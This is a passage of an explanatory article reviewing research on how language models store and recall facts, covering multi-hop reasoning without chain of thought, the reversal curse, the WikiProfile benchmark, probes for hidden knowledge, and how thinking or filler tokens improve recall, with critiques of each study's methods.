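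Allen-Zhu and Li asked models some questions about birth months, such as whether a person was born in an even month or whose birth month came later. Other questions used an invented ranking that gave each of 100 majors a "luckiness" from 0 to 99, so a model could not have learned it anywhere else. They trained one set of models to answer directly and another on a mixture in which half of the examples stated the fact before the answer, as in "October. Yes." The table gives accuracy in percent.

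| Question | People in training | Chance | Trained on direct answers | Mixed training, fact written first | Mixed training, direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 | 80.3 |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 50,000 | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 | 86.7 |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 | 55.0 |
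| By how much? | 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 | 1.2 |

The model had stored nearly every fact it needed, but it could not compare two majors unless it wrote them down first. Training it to write them down did not enable it to compare majors without doing so, and neither did training it to answer simple questions, such as what someone had studied.

With the fact written first, almost all the remaining errors are errors of recall. If the model writes the right fact with probability h and otherwise guesses with success rate g, its accuracy should be

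h + (1 − h) · g

For even months with 10,000 people in training, h was 91.0% and g is 50%, which gives 95.5%, close to the measured 94.2%.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models cannot efficiently learn even one step of this kind without writing the fact out. The word "efficiently" matters because the model did learn to sort the 12 months into two groups by answering directly, but it needed tens of thousands of examples. They also trained a larger model on 5 million people, with questions about 2.5 million of them. They describe its comparisons of majors as barely better than random, yet their results show 69.7% accuracy for direct answers. When asked how much luckier one major was than another, the model remained at chance, with 1.2% accuracy.

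The difficulty is with facts stored in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that GPT-4 could determine whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing down the sum, because the numbers were in the prompt. Writing down a recalled fact likewise puts it in the context, where the model can use it in the rest of its computation.

The order in which models learned facts also matters. Some models that could give a full birth date struggled to give only the year, apparently because they had learned the year as what follows the month and day. If every biography began with the name, the models could almost never identify the person from a full set of details. Recalling facts first can help here only when the model has memorized something that links the two directions. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 gave the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of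 the time. But it could find the previous verse in the Bible by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number.

### Whether later models still need to write the fact down

Allen-Zhu and Li ran a similar test on GPT-4 in 2023. They picked people from Wikipedia whose birth dates the models could recall, and asked whether one was born before another, allowing only a yes or no. GPT-4 was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910, slightly below the 54.5% expected from guessing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the difference reflects how many relevant examples were in GPT-4's training data. A rough idea of when people lived may also be enough to order two born decades apart, but not two born in the same decade. In May 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still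 made such mistakes.

Later researchers have mostly studied questions that chain two facts together. For example, to say which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports on models, including GPT-4o, that were trained further on invented facts. Without a chain of thought, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. This limits how far the results on invented people apply to well-known facts, which a model has seen many times in many contexts.

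Newer models do better on natural facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on new questions about facts they already knew and required them to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-fact questions and 34% of the three-fact questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, more than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Writing out the steps in a chain of thought still helped on the multiple-choice questions of *Omanic* (2026), which need several facts each. It raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 62.0% to 76.7% and GPT-4o from 39.5% to 66.9%. Claude Opus 4.5, the newer model, started higher and gained less. According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at answering questions that need several facts without a chain of thought, though it still does badly on some of them.

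## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

When a model gets a factual question wrong, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but the model can't recall it. Recalling related facts first should help mainly in the second case. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to tell the two cases apart. They report that leading models store more facts than they can recall. This gap is probably real, but the test's scoring rules make it look larger than it is.

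### Ten questions about each fact

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, following a long series of prompts, picked out names, dates and other items that the preceding text pointed to but did not make obvious. It wrote questions about each fact and used Google searches to check that every question had only one right answer. If one question failed the check, Calderon and colleagues dropped the whole fact. They then reviewed the facts that the strongest models struggled with and removed 43 faulty ones, which left 2,150.

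One of the facts they use to explain the method is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A fact like this has ten questions:

- Two include the original text up to the missing item. In one the model continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about it.
- Two ask where Oasis played their first gig, in different wordings and without the text. Calderon and colleagues call these direct questions, meaning that they follow the order of the original sentence.
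- Two reverse the order and ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.
- The last four repeat the previous four as multiple choice, with four options each.

Thirteen models, from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro down to a version of Google's open Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which made about 4.5 million answers. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 have no built-in thinking, so for them a prompt asked for a chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers. If c answers to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, its score is

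g(q) = c / (c + i)

Answers that are only partly right, or impossible to mark, don't count. A model encodes a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two questions that include the original text, and it knows the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four questions that don't:

encoded: max(g₁, g₂) > 0.5

known: min(g₃, g₄, g₅, g₆) > 0.5

If eight answers can be marked, at least five must be correct for a score above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues always test encoding with thinking turned off, so that the model cannot infer a fact it has not stored.

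Each fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table shows what a model does with the Oasis fact in each.

| Profile | Names the Boardwalk, given the original text | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
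| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

In the last profile, the model might combine the fact that Oasis came from Manchester with the fact that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there.

### What the models had stored

The table gives results for seven of the 13 models as percentages of all the facts. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of encoded facts that a model recalled directly.

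| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall only with thinking | Recall failure | Direct recall, as a share of encoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
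| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but failed to recall 26% of the facts, and the figure for GPT-5 was 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. Of the facts that the models did not know even with thinking, recall failures made up 72% for GPT-5.2 and 87% for Gemini 3 Pro.

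Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model bigger improves what it stores more than what it can recall, because the share of recall failures grows from the smallest Gemma model to the larger ones. But a model can only fail to recall a fact that it has encoded, and the smallest Gemma had encoded very little. The last column of the table avoids this problem by showing the share of encoded facts that each model recalled directly. That share rose from 6% to 47% as Gemma grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, so the bigger models in this family both encode more facts and recall more of those they encode.

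### How the definitions widen the gap

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, and as known if it passes all four of another set. Suppose a model had a 93% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.07² = 99.5% of the facts and know 0.93⁴ = 75% of them. These figures are close to Gemini 3 Pro's 98% and 72%, even though this hypothetical model is as likely to pass ordinary questions as questions that include the original text.

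Calderon and colleagues deliberately set different standards for storing a fact and knowing it. They argue that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas someone who knows a fact should be able to answer any reasonable question about it. That is a sensible use of "know", but because the standards differ, the difference between the two percentages does not measure how much harder recall is than storage.

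Requiring a model to pass all four questions lowers its pass rate more when it fails different facts on different questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reversed questions for 74.0%, and all four for about 65%. The last figure would have been 74% if the failures had overlapped completely and 61% if they had been unrelated, which suggests that GPT-5 mostly failed the two kinds of question on different facts.

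GPT-5 therefore failed to recall 35% of its encoded facts by the official definition, but 17% if only the direct questions count. The second figure is the fairer comparison, since the encoding questions also run in the direct order and ask for the same answer. Completing a sentence about Oasis with "the Boardwalk" does not show that GPT-5 can get from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Even 17% is on the high side, because GPT-5 has to pass only one question for a fact to count as encoded but two for it to count as recalled. A cleaner test would compare a single direct question with the same question placed after the original text. WikiProfile contains both, though the published table of profiles does not separate them.

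A model may also be able to guess the fact from the original text. The median text is about 100 words long, and a paragraph that mentions Manchester and a rock band in the early 1990s leaves far fewer possible clubs. The prompt used to select the facts includes a warning against items that are easy to guess, but one of its examples of an excellent choice is "tennis player" in a sentence that introduces Liam Broady as a British professional, which a model could complete by luck. A model can make such guesses even with thinking turned off.

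Gemma's smallest version encoded 14% of the facts, so a very small model can guess at most 14% of them correctly. A larger model presumably guesses better. Calderon and colleagues could measure how often models guess correctly by giving them passages about events from after their training text ended, where every correct completion would be a guess.

### Rare facts and popular facts

Kandpal and colleagues attributed poor answers on obscure subjects to a lack of exposure in training. Calderon and colleagues think the newest models have mostly overcome this problem. They compared rare facts, from the 20% of articles with the fewest page views, with popular facts, from the 20% with the most. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap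 of 21 points.

Multiplying the share of facts Gemini had encoded by the share of those it could recall directly gives the share of all facts it could recall directly, about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, so most of the gap comes from recall.

In relative terms, the gap between rare and popular facts is larger for storage than for recall. A rare fact was 11 times as likely as a popular one to be missing from the model (5.5% against 0.5%), but an encoded rare fact was only 2.4 times as likely as an encoded popular one to go unrecalled (36.7% against 15.4%). Exposure therefore still matters for storage, but the difference is only 5 percentage points because few facts fail the lenient encoding test. Requiring correct answers to all four questions also widens the recall gap. If the questions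 were independent, recall rates of 63.3% and 84.6% would correspond to about 89% and 96% on each question, a gap of 7 points instead of 21.

Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted appearances directly, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. On multiple-choice questions about people, places and other subjects whose names appear exactly once in that text, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 86.5% for the most frequent subjects. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% and 92.2%. Picking at random would give 25%.

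To test whether the smaller model had stored the rare facts anyway, Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe on its hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe scored 84% on rare subjects, and they conclude that the facts were encoded but did not reach the output. The gap between the probe's 84% and the model's 54% does not show this, because the two scores are not on the same scale. On the most frequent subjects, the probe scored 82%, lower than the model's own accuracy. *Inside-Out* also points out that a probe can label single answers correctly by detecting that the model is unsure, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without having stored the right one.

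Another result in *LUMOS* supports the recall explanation somewhat better. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy on rare subjects from 53.6% to 63.3%, even though the examples did not contain the facts being tested. But the examples may only have taught the model the format, and they did not help the largest version.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model can learn a fact in one direction and be unable to use it in the other. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences about invented people, each in 30 wordings. One sentence described Daphne Barrington as the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The model produced the right description half the time when a question gave the name first, as the training sentences had, but it never produced the right name when a question gave the description.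 The correct name was no more probable than another name picked at random from the training sentences.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. As they acknowledge, this experiment is less conclusive than the first because nobody outside OpenAI can check how often each order appears in GPT-4's training text.

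Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few words and names occur very often and most occur rarely. A fact about an obscure person may therefore appear in only one order on the whole internet. They propose training on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

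WikiProfile shows the reversal curse in a milder form. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled fewer facts when the questions were reversed, and GPT-5's recall fell by 9 points. But with multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed version, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that "the reversal curse is a recall problem". They argue that a model that can pick out the right answer must have stored the link in both directions.

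Multiple choice does not test the backward link, though. Once "Oasis" is among the options, a model that has stored only the forward fact, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, can check each band and choose the one that fits. This matters because Berglund and colleagues' models had learned the forward fact and had no trace of the backward one. One would expect the same multiple-choice result whether or not a model has stored the backward link.

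Some reversed questions may also be easier because of their options. In one of the paper's examples, the reversed question is which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The answer is the Scottish band Love and Money, and the question itself rules out one of the other three options, Friends Again. In the direct version, two of the wrong options are members of Friends Again, and the model must know who they are to exclude them.

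Ye and colleagues' results show how much a model can gain by eliminating wrong options. They wrote multiple-choice questions about events after OLMo 2's release and kept only those that none of three versions of the model had ever answered correctly without options. With options, the 7-billion-parameter version got about 33% right and the 32-billion-parameter version about 44%, compared with the 25% expected from chance. A model's ability to recognise an answer is therefore weak evidence that it had stored that answer.

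If the models have only the forward link, recall-then-reason should help with reversed questions. A model that first lists bands from Manchester can replace a hard reversed question with a series of easy direct ones. Thinking does seem to help more with reversed questions. In GPT-5, it raised recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, shrinking the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

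### What thinking recovers

Thinking also improved recall more for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap from 21 points to 12.5.

Overall, the models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model recall stored facts rather than deduce new ones.

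The lower range is based on few facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them. The comparison is more informative for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that failed to encode about 360 facts. With thinking, GPT-5-mini recovered 19% of these, compared with 52% of the facts it had encoded but missed. The two groups differ in more than encoding, though, because facts that a model cannot complete even from their original paragraph are likely to be harder in general.

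The 40% to 65% also counts gains without subtracting losses, which are facts that pass the test with thinking off but fail it with thinking on. Chance alone would produce some recoveries, because a fact that narrowly misses the threshold, with four right answers in eight, may pass on another round of eight whether or not the model thinks. But chance would produce about as many losses, and Calderon and colleagues describe the effect of the losses on their totals as slight, so most of the recoveries are probably due to thinking.

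### Checks, and the limits of Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues checked whether their results depended on their choices of method. They tried thresholds other than 0.5, up to 0.99, at which every markable answer to a question must be correct. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, recall failures still accounted for much of the error, and more than 10% of facts were still known only with thinking. Three ways of treating partly correct answers gave similar profiles. GPT-5 also marked 4,160 of the answers and agreed with Gemini 98.2% of the time. Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 tests, and reversed questions were still harder when the researchers compared answers of the same type, such as people with people.

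They also checked a sample of 50 facts that three out of four strong models got wrong, and found 3 faulty questions. Errors at that rate would inflate the number of recall failures only slightly. None of these checks relaxes the rule that a fact counts as encoded with one pass but as known only with four. That rule probably affects the results more than the threshold does.

The 95–98% may not apply to facts from sources other than Wikipedia, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. They chose Wikipedia because its articles were likely to be in the training text, and they wanted facts that even small models might have stored. Their rare facts come from the least-read fifth of their articles, but each one appears in the opening paragraph of an English Wikipedia page, which other websites copy freely. Facts about a village council or a small company may have appeared in the training text only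 once or not at all. For those, the older explanation, that the model lacks the knowledge, may still be right.

### Right answers that never come out

Facts can also be harder to access than WikiProfile's design can show. *Inside-Out*, which shares some researchers with WikiProfile, examined whether a model can recognize a correct answer that it would never write itself.

The experiment used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions of four kinds, on who wrote a book, who manufactures a product, which label a musician records for and whom a person married. Each model answered every question 1,000 times. The researchers added the correct answer to the list if the model had not produced it, and then scored every answer in several ways. Their measure of knowledge for a question is

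K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

A pair is correctly ordered if the right answer has the higher score. Three scores used only what a user could observe, such as the probability of the model writing the answer. The fourth, the internal score, came from a linear probe trained on the model's hidden states for other questions. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than every observable score.

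The worked example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three of the scores for each answer by Gemma 2, an earlier Google model.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked whether it is right | Internal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
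| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the internal score put it first.

The internal score gave the highest K for every model and every kind of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama 3. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer first even though all 1,000 answers were wrong. That share falls to 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also requires the model to give the right answer a probability below 1%.

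It is less clear whether these cases amount to knowledge. A random score would put the added answer first one time in m + 1, where m is the number of distinct wrong answers, or one time in five with the four wrong answers in the Volvo example. The 9% is roughly one in six of the questions that the model never got right, so chance would explain the whole effect if the lists were usually that short. They are probably much longer for questions about spouses or authors, where a model that doesn't know the answer can produce hundreds of different names, so chance would explain very little there.

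A more general objection is that a probe may pick up clues in the answer's wording. In the Volvo example, a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also have scored 8/8. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models wrote their own answers, a classifier using only ten features of the answer text matched or beat probes on hidden states. It argues that researchers must rule out such clues to establish that a model knows more than it shows.

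Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues raise a related doubt in *Masked by Consensus*. In their standard evaluation, a probe on a model's own hidden states was no better at predicting whether the model would answer correctly than a probe on another model's states. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. This finding applies less to *Inside-Out*, which ranks answers to the same question, so the probe cannot benefit from differences in difficulty between questions.

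*Inside-Out* also tested whether the internal score could be used to get better answers. When the models picked the most probable token at each step, they were right 21.2% of the time on average. A majority vote over 1,000 answers raised this to only 22.0%, choosing the answer that the model was most likely to write raised it to 22.3%, and choosing the answer with the highest internal score raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever it was missing, choosing by internal score reached 32.0%. Most of the possible gain was therefore in answers that the models never wrote, and drawing more samples would not have reached them.

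## Switching thinking on and off

Turning on a model's thinking helps more than drawing extra samples. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three reasoning models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, all three gave correct answers that they almost never gave with it off, even to questions that need only one fact. Both modes use the same weights, so the gains cannot come from differences in stored knowledge.

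The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's open Qwen3-32B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, repeating each question 100 times with thinking on and 100 times with it off. Gekhman and colleagues attribute the gain to two mechanisms. Writing any text, even text with no useful content, gives the model more computation before it answers. Writing related facts also makes the right answer easier to produce, an effect called factual priming.

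### One attempt and a hundred

Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 56.9% on EntityQuestions. The figures with thinking leave out 25 and 39 questions, respectively, so these gains are approximate. On its own, such a gain could mean only that thinking makes a model more consistent about answers it already gives some of the time.

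Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right, can tell the difference. If a model is right with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and two questions on which thinking adds about the same at k = 1 can look quite different at k = 100.

| Chance of a right answer per attempt, thinking off → on | pass@1 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% → 10% | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.994 → 1.000 |
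| 0.01% → 5% | 0.0001 → 0.05 | 0.01 → 0.994 |

In the first row, the model could already produce the answer without thinking, and thinking only made the answer more frequent. In the second row, the model could produce the answer only with thinking. Thinking raised pass@k at large k for all three models on both question sets, so a good part of its effect must be of the second kind. Earlier research on maths and code usually found gains at small k that faded at large k, but it compared ordinary models with versions trained to reason, rather than the same model with thinking on and off.

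The word "unreachable" calls for some care, partly because some of the gain at large k could come from guessing. SimpleQA-Verified includes questions about years, and a model that varies its guesses will hit the right year fairly often in 100 attempts. Thinking probably makes answers more varied, because each attempt starts from a different text. Calderon and colleagues checked for this in their own data and ruled out variety as the main reason thinking helps. Lucky guesses are also rare on the questions from EntityQuestions, such as who wrote a book.

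The other reason applies only to Qwen3-32B. Before picking each token, the sampler discards the least probable candidates. Gekhman and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings, which keep enough candidates to cover 95% of the probability with thinking on but only 80% with it off. An answer that begins with an unlikely token can therefore be impossible with thinking off but still possible, though rare, with it on, whatever the thinking contains. The two Gemini models had the same settings in both modes, so their results are cleaner evidence of the effect of thinking.

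To compare many conditions at once, Gekhman and colleagues reduce each pair of curves to one number, Ω, which they call reasoning effectiveness. It is a weighted average over k of the relative gain:

Ω = Σₖ wₖ · (pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) / pass@k without

where the weights wₖ add up to 1. A value of 0 means that thinking made no difference. Because Ω is relative, it favours sets on which the model does badly. Going by single attempts alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was about 35% on SimpleQA-Verified and 25% on EntityQuestions, although in percentage points the second gain was larger (11 against 7).

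### Questions with more steps did not gain more

Gekhman and colleagues found that a question's complexity did not predict how much thinking helped with it. If thinking had helped by breaking problems into steps, which is the usual explanation, questions with several steps should have gained the most.

The likely reason is that these questions were hard because of the facts the model had to recall, not because they were complex. EntityQuestions showed a large gain even though it contains only questions like "Who is the author of this book?", which can't be broken into steps. Some facts are harder to recall than others, and a short question can ask for a very obscure one. A two-step question needs two facts, and the model still has to recall both after dividing it up.

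An independent comparison in *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing for Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-32B. The table gives the percentage of right answers when the model answered directly and when it used its built-in thinking.

| Question set | Steps | Direct answer | With thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | one | 30.8 | 33.8 |
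| TriviaQA | one | 50.9 | 60.1 |
| PopQA | one | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| HotpotQA | several | 36.2 | 33.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | several | 28.2 | 26.5 |
| MuSiQue | several | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Bamboogle | several | 14.4 | 40.8 |

Scores rose on all three sets of one-step questions. On the sets with several steps, the change ranged from a small loss to a very large gain on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Each prompt also contained up to ten retrieved facts, so the test was not closed-book, but the program had removed every fact that mentioned the right answer.

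### Thinking with the content removed

To find out how much the content of the thinking matters, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the text that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written while thinking (called a trace) with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The model then answered as if it had written this itself. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
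| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated to the same length | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Normal thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

On a single attempt, filler text gave roughly three quarters or more of the gain from real thinking, which is surprisingly high. The estimate is rough because the last row leaves out a few questions.

Empty text can help because a model passes every token through all its layers, and each layer can use what the layer below computed at earlier positions. A few hundred filler tokens therefore give the model a few hundred more positions at which to work on the question before it produces the first word of its answer. When a model writes a fact down instead, a result from its last layer becomes a word that its first layer can read, so later computation can start from a finished result. Filler cannot pass on results this way because its words are fixed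 in advance.

Turning thinking on might improve a model's answers even when the thinking section is empty, because the model has learned in training that careful answers follow thinking sections. A control with only "Let me think." in the thinking section tests for this. It puts the model in thinking mode with almost no extra tokens, so any further gain from full-length filler must come from its length. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that Gemini has some bias in favour of thinking mode, in which case the increase from 20.6% to 26.2% overstates the effect of extra computation.

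To illustrate the role of length, they use a question about the year the American chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019. With thinking on, it gave the right year, 2018, although its trace did little more than restate the question and plan a web search. It also answered 2018 with the full-length filler, but gave a wrong year with the single repeat. The example illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it, because a model that knows the year only roughly will sometimes give the correct one.

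### What happens inside the filler

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that replacing a chain of thought with dots did not help commercial models in 2023. Such filler tokens often help recent models, without any special training. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on questions combining three facts when 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3 ...") came before the answer, and 18% without them.

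Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states they could examine. They put dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. These are DeepSeek V3's scores in percent.

| Task | Example | No filler | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall one fact and add a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 | 72 |
| Recall two facts and add them | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21 | 24 |
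| Recall a name and pick out a letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 | 70 |
| Solve a chain of equations | All the numbers are in the prompt | 31 | 61 |

The model did useful computation at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues transplanted the internal results stored at the filler positions of one question into another question that differed only in the fact. The answer to the first question then rose from about 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. They could also read the recalled facts from the hidden states at the filler positions, usually the first fact at early positions and the second at later ones.

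These results are better evidence for extra computation than for better recall. The biggest gain came from the equations, which require no recall. When the model got a two-fact question wrong, its hidden states usually contained both facts but not their sum, so it had recalled what it needed and failed to add. Gekhman and colleagues' questions involve no arithmetic, though, and no one has yet examined what Gemini's hidden states contain at the filler positions when it recalls Pennington's year.

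Another explanation involves no computation on the question. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) placed long runs of meaningless tokens, such as slashes, before a maths problem. Accuracy rose slightly in six models, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on one set of 500 problems. The model processes these tokens before it reaches the problem, so it cannot be working on the problem yet. Shi and colleagues found that the extra tokens shift the attention output of the other tokens in a nearly constant direction, which leaves fewer of the first layer's activations close to zero. They produced a similar gain by moving those activations directly, without adding tokens.

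The position of the filler could distinguish the two accounts, but the evidence conflicts. Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, which is where Gekhman and colleagues put it. Brauer and colleagues also found that scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped about 10 points less than ordered ones on the Mozart task, which a general shift in activations would not obviously explain. Shi and colleagues used different models and tasks and report much smaller gains, so both effects may be real. The shift in activations seems too weak, though, to explain a gain of 10 points on EntityQuestions.

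### Too much filler

More filler does not always help, which suggests that extra computation is not all that matters. Gekhman and colleagues varied the filler's length for Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then shrank. At every length, it was smaller than the benefit of normal thinking. Brauer and colleagues also found that gains in their models levelled off and then fell at very long lengths.

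Nobody has established why, but the way attention works offers a plausible reason. At each position a model divides a fixed budget of attention among all the earlier tokens. If the question's tokens together have a raw weight of Q and each of n filler tokens has a weight of f, the question receives the share

Q / (Q + n · f)

which falls as n grows. In DeepSeek V3, attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8% without filler and was only 3% to 4% at the same layer with it. This did no harm at moderate lengths because the filler positions had themselves read the question and passed on what they found. With thousands of identical tokens, each new one adds little that the others did not already hold, while the dilution continues. A text that repeats the same three words thousands of times is also unlike anything the model saw in training, which could disturb it in other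 ways.

Users can't do much with extra computation, because the best trace length is not known in advance and, as Gekhman and colleagues note, longer traces are not consistently better. Recalled facts are easier to act on, because users can check whether a trace contains any.

### Taking the facts out of a trace

The experiment on factual priming keeps only the facts that the model recalled while thinking and discards everything else. It works in stages, each carried out by a language model with its own prompt:

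- Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts every concrete fact from the trace. "The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik" counts, but a bare keyword, a plan to search or a remark that the question is about Iceland does not.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash deletes facts that only repeat the question.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro deletes every statement that links the answer to the question. It does this twice, once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model actually gave, which may be different.

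This leaves a short list of related facts, which Gekhman and colleagues used in two ways. In one condition, they replaced all of the model's thinking with the list before it answered. In the other, they turned thinking off, put the list in the prompt, and told the model to ignore it if it was unhelpful.

Any text gives the model some extra computation, so each condition needed a control of the same length without facts. For the list that replaced the thinking, the control was again "Let me think." For the list in the prompt, it was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context.", repeated. This sentence may have lowered the control's score a little, because it implies that the model has no information to use. "Let me think." doesn't have this problem.

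In both conditions the facts did considerably better than the filler. They did best when they replaced the thinking, and on EntityQuestions a short list of facts matched full thinking with far less text. The facts therefore help beyond the computation that any text of that length allows. But the filler had also recovered most of the gain, so the two effects overlap and can't be added.

How much this result shows depends on the deletion stage, because a model could read the answer off a list that stated it. Gekhman and colleagues kept facts that mention the answer in some other connection, since a model may recall the right author among several candidates before it decides. But naming the right author anywhere in the list makes the question easier, much as multiple choice is easier than an open question. They therefore also ran a strict version with thinking off, in which they deleted every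 fact that mentioned the answer or a broader or narrower form of it. The score fell, as expected, but was still well above the filler's, so facts that never mention the answer must help too.

The experiment does not test whether the help comes from particular facts or from any text on the subject. A control using randomly chosen true statements about the same person or book would show that. The result also does not mean that a model with thinking off would benefit as much from facts it recalled itself, since these facts came from a trace the model wrote with thinking on, whereas a recall-then-reason prompt makes it list them with thinking off.

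### The tenth king of Nepal

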